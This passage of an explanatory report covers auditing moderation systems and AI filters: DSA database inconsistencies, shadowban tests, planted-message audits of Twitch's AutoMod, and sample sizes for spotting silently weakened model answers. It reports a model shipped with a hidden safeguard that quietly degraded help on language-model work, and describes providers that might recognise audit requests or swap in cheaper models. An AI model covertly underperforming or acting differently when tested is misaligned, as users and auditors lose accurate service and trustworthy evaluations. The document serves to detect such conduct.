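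*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the first 100 days of entries from eight social media platforms with the platforms' own reports. X reported using automation for 36.5% of its actions against content and 74.3% of those against accounts, but in the database it marked every decision as free of automation. Meta reported that about 94% of Facebook's removals and 98% of Instagram's were automatic, yet it marked no database entries as fully automated.

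Meta may have used a different definition, since it labelled nearly all its decisions "partially automated" and has people check the accuracy of its software. X's entries are harder to explain, because they would mean that staff found and judged more than 400,000 items by hand, each on the day it appeared. The label matters to users because some of their rights under the GDPR depend on whether a person took part in the decision.

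### After the common template

In July 2025 the Commission introduced a common template for the reports. Trujillo and colleagues checked whether it had helped, using the same eight platforms' reports and 630 million database entries for the second half of that year. They rated each platform on the timeliness, consistency and completeness of its database entries and on the format, consistency and completeness of its report, and found none adequate on all six.

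| Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | TikTok used wrong codes for seven of the 24 official EU languages |
| Timeliness | X sent no entries on 52 days, and its median delay was 31 days |
| Consistency | YouTube reported 30 million actions that it had taken against users' content on its own initiative, but the database held 170,000 |
| Completeness | Pinterest gave no accuracy figures by language |

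A platform could do well on one dimension and badly on another. LinkedIn sent its entries promptly every day, but it reported taking 4 million actions on its own initiative and entered only 150,000. The mismatch over automation also persisted under the new template, with X still marking almost every entry as manual and Meta still marking none as fully automated.

The new accuracy figures are not much use either. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation and a recall (the share of violating content that the software caught) of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for users' content. The 0.15% figure more likely reflects an odd way of counting than a filter that misses nearly everything, but an outsider can't tell.

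When two records disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Trujillo and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison can't find actions that a platform left out of both records. If a platform demoted a user without recording it, its database entries and report could still agree.

### An election in the records

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to check whether platforms moderated differently around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. Several platforms had said in their risk reports that they would take special measures. The researchers analysed 1.58 billion entries from March to October and found no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions that they could trace to the elections.

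The researchers also examined eight unusual spikes. Only one was clearly linked to the elections. It came in September, when LinkedIn acted against comments posted about 45 days earlier. The researchers could identify it because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for harm to elections. Most of the other spikes were impossible to interpret. On Facebook's busiest day, for example, the entries cited only a broad section of Meta's terms. Across the platforms, an average of 41% of entries used the catch-all category "scope of platform service", only slightly less than the 43% a year earlier.

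The lack of change doesn't prove that the platforms did nothing. Preventive measures may produce no entries, and vague categories can hide a shift from one kind of content to another. Some of the data were also wrong. On one day, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries in which the decision was dated before the post.

### Comparing expected with observed visibility

A shadowban audit compares how visible an account should be with how visible it is. The comparison is easiest when the expected result is certain. For example, an account should appear when somebody searches for its exact name.

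Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, ran three tests of this kind on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles. They checked whether Twitter suggested the account to other users, whether the account appeared in search results, and whether its posts showed up in conversations. An account that failed any test counted as restricted. The share of restricted accounts ranged from 0.50% in the networks around French members of parliament to 2.34% in those around randomly chosen users. Nicholas cites the higher figure as nearly one in 40.

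Twitter had blamed bugs for such restrictions, but Le Merrer and colleagues found that restricted accounts were clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, 45% were restricted. Random bugs would have spread the restrictions evenly, so they are a very unlikely cause. The clustering doesn't rule out a fault that affects connected accounts, or reveal anyone's motive. The tests don't flag accounts with normal visibility, but they miss other kinds of demotion, so the true share of demoted accounts may be higher.

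Demotion in a feed is harder to test because nobody knows how many views a post should get. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) divided each post's views by its author's number of followers. The median ratio for tweets without links was higher than for tweets with links to outside websites, by a factor of about eight in a set about the war in Ukraine and about four in a set about the 2024 US election. The researchers suspect the algorithm but accept that they can't establish the cause without seeing it.

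### How pooled data create a false result

The TikTok audit by Ibrahim and Girmay found a gap in reach in pooled hourly readings but not between whole accounts, which shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. The 173,050 readings of relevant videos contained only about as much information as 960 independent videos, and the videos came from a few dozen accounts.

To check for false positives, the researchers repeatedly assigned accounts to sides at random, which removed any real difference between the sides. A sound test should then report a gap about 5% of the time. The comparison of accounts reported one 4% of the time, and the pooled comparison reported one 95% of the time.

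A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. Here, the same accounts showed a clear difference in likes, shares and saves per view, so the method could find large differences. Ibrahim and Girmay also calculated which gaps in reach they could rule out. On two of the topics, the results rule out one side's account having greater reach in more than about three-quarters of random pairings with an account from the other side, but they don't rule out 60%. On the third topic, which had only 11 accounts, they rule out very little.

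"We found no large gap between these groups" is a fair conclusion from such a study, but "this platform doesn't shadowban" isn't.

### Planting messages in a live filter

An AI pipeline is easier to test when the tester controls what goes in. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the live-streaming site Twitch, this way. They opened channels that only they could see and sent more than 107,000 messages from labeled datasets. One program posted the messages, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third collected AutoMod's reports of blocked messages.

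AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest setting. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor AutoMod's reports. Most of them contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that another filter removed them before they reached AutoMod. They could tell that these messages were missing only because they knew exactly what they had sent.

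An auditor could test the invented city's filter in the same way. If the city claims that the filter wrongly drops 1% of harmless messages, the auditor could plant 500 harmless complaints and expect to lose about five. Losing 20 would contradict the claim, while losing none would suggest a rate below about 0.6%. If a dropped complaint had no entry in the city's log, the log would be incomplete.

The planted complaints have to look like ordinary mail. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires the same of tests of AI providers, because a dishonest provider could recognise suspicious requests and treat them differently. The auditor also needs an agreement with somebody senior. Twitch kept banning the researchers' programs, so they had to create 30 developer accounts. In a city, one official outside the complaints team should hold the list of planted messages,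 so that nobody sends a repair crew to a pothole that doesn't exist.

Results also go out of date. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, warns that their performance may change over time. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after each change to the filter.

The auditor can find out what triggers a filter by sending pairs of complaints that differ in a single feature, such as the weedkiller complaint with and without its safety sheet. If 40 of 50 complaints with a safety sheet disappear and all 50 without one arrive, the attachment is the cause. Other pairs could compare a quoted insult with a paraphrase, or a typed letter with a photograph of it.

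### Why weakened answers are hard to detect

An auditor can identify a refusal from a single response. If a provider refuses 5% of questions on some subject, an auditor who asks 59 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. A single bad answer doesn't prove that a filter acted, because models sometimes give bad answers without one. The auditor has to show that bad answers are more common when the filter is likely to act.

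Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that silently weakened its help with developing language models. An auditor who suspects a similar safeguard in another model could give that model each coding task twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of forecasting the weather. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only pairs in which one attempt succeeds and the other fails show which version does better.

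If d is the share of pairs with different outcomes and Δ is the drop in the success rate, the auditor needs roughly

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / Δ² = 7.84 × d / Δ².

The two numbers in brackets set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real drop at 80%. Detecting a five-point drop when 15% of pairs differ takes 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 pairs. In about 71 of them, the two versions would have different outcomes. Without weakening, each version should fail in about half of those 71, but with a five-point drop, the suspect version would fail in about 47 and the neutral version in about 24.

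| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed for a five-point drop | Pairs needed for a one-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 7,800 |
| 15% | 470 | 11,800 |
| 33% | 1,030 | 25,900 |

The last row closely matches an example in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), where success falls from 65% to 60% and the test needs 1,028 pairs. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut with standard sample-size calculators gives half the right number.

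Auditors can save effort by leaving out tasks that a model always passes or always fails. These tasks add no information, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). The same paper found that ignoring the pairing of results by task can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. An auditor would then need roughly five times as many tasks for the same precision. Ten rewordings of one task don't count as ten tasks, because their results aren't independent.

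The table understates the difficulty in other ways. If the safeguard acts on only one task in five, a 25-point drop on those tasks becomes a five-point drop overall. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, so 1,030 randomly chosen requests would probably not trigger it. The auditor therefore has to guess correctly which subject triggers it. The language-model version of a task may also be harder than the weather version, so the auditor should give the same pairs of tasks to a model without the suspected safeguard for comparison.

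*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds checks on the test itself. The auditor first confirms that the test finds no difference between two samples from the same model, and then that it detects a known difference. The auditor also decides in advance how small a difference to treat as no difference. If 470 pairs then show no drop, a true drop of much more than five points on those subjects is unlikely, but a one-point drop is still quite possible.

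Switching to another model can be easier to detect than weakening the same one, at least when the model's weights are public. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider quietly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, calculates how unlikely that model would be to write each response, and counts the responses that still look too unlikely after an adjustment for ordinary differences in settings. In 13 of 16 test settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a switch in 10% of responses using 200 requests. It wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9% of the time.

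In one setting, though, it never detected a 10% switch to the model's previous release. It can't test closed models such as Claude Fable 5, because an auditor can't run them locally. It might also miss an answer that a provider had weakened through a hidden system prompt, because it treats that prompt as an ordinary setting.

### Access and a better format

An auditor needs to read some of the messages a filter dropped, because published records and outside tests don't show how often it is wrong on real mail. The city could let the auditor draw 400 dropped messages at random and label them on city premises, under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor should work from the mail server's list of message numbers, not the filter's log, so that the city can't leave out embarrassing cases.

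Everyone else could get monthly counts by category. Every message received should count as either passed or dropped, and every dropped message should belong to one category, so that the totals add up. The city should also publish how many senders it notified, how many drops it reversed, and the error rate from the labelled sample.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend more mandatory fields, clearer definitions, automatic validation and a hash of each submitted file. A format for AI filters could build on these:

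| Fault in the EU records | Rule for a filter's records |
|---|---|
| Catch-all categories | Every entry needs a specific rule code, and the owner publishes the share of "other" |
| Empty optional fields | A short list of mandatory fields, with "not recorded" as an explicit value |
| Different meanings of "automated" | "Fully automated" means that no person read the item before the filter's action took effect |
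| Conflicting totals | Software produces the entries and the totals from the same log |
| Late or missing entries | A fixed publication date, even when the count is zero |
| Impossible dates and wrong codes | Software rejects the file until the owner corrects it |
| Actions missing from every record | An auditor compares the log with the mail server and with planted messages |

Each entry should also identify what the filter acted on, such as a message, an attachment, a retrieved document or a draft reply. In the EU database, platforms often recorded actions against whole accounts under the content type "other", because the original format had no option for accounts.

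AI providers should report refusals, fallbacks and weakened answers in the same format, with a separate count for each. For weakened answers, they could also let auditors compare how the same model does on the same tasks with the safeguard on and off, which outsiders cannot do alone. Auditors would then no longer have to write a neutral version of each task or wonder whether it was easier than the original.
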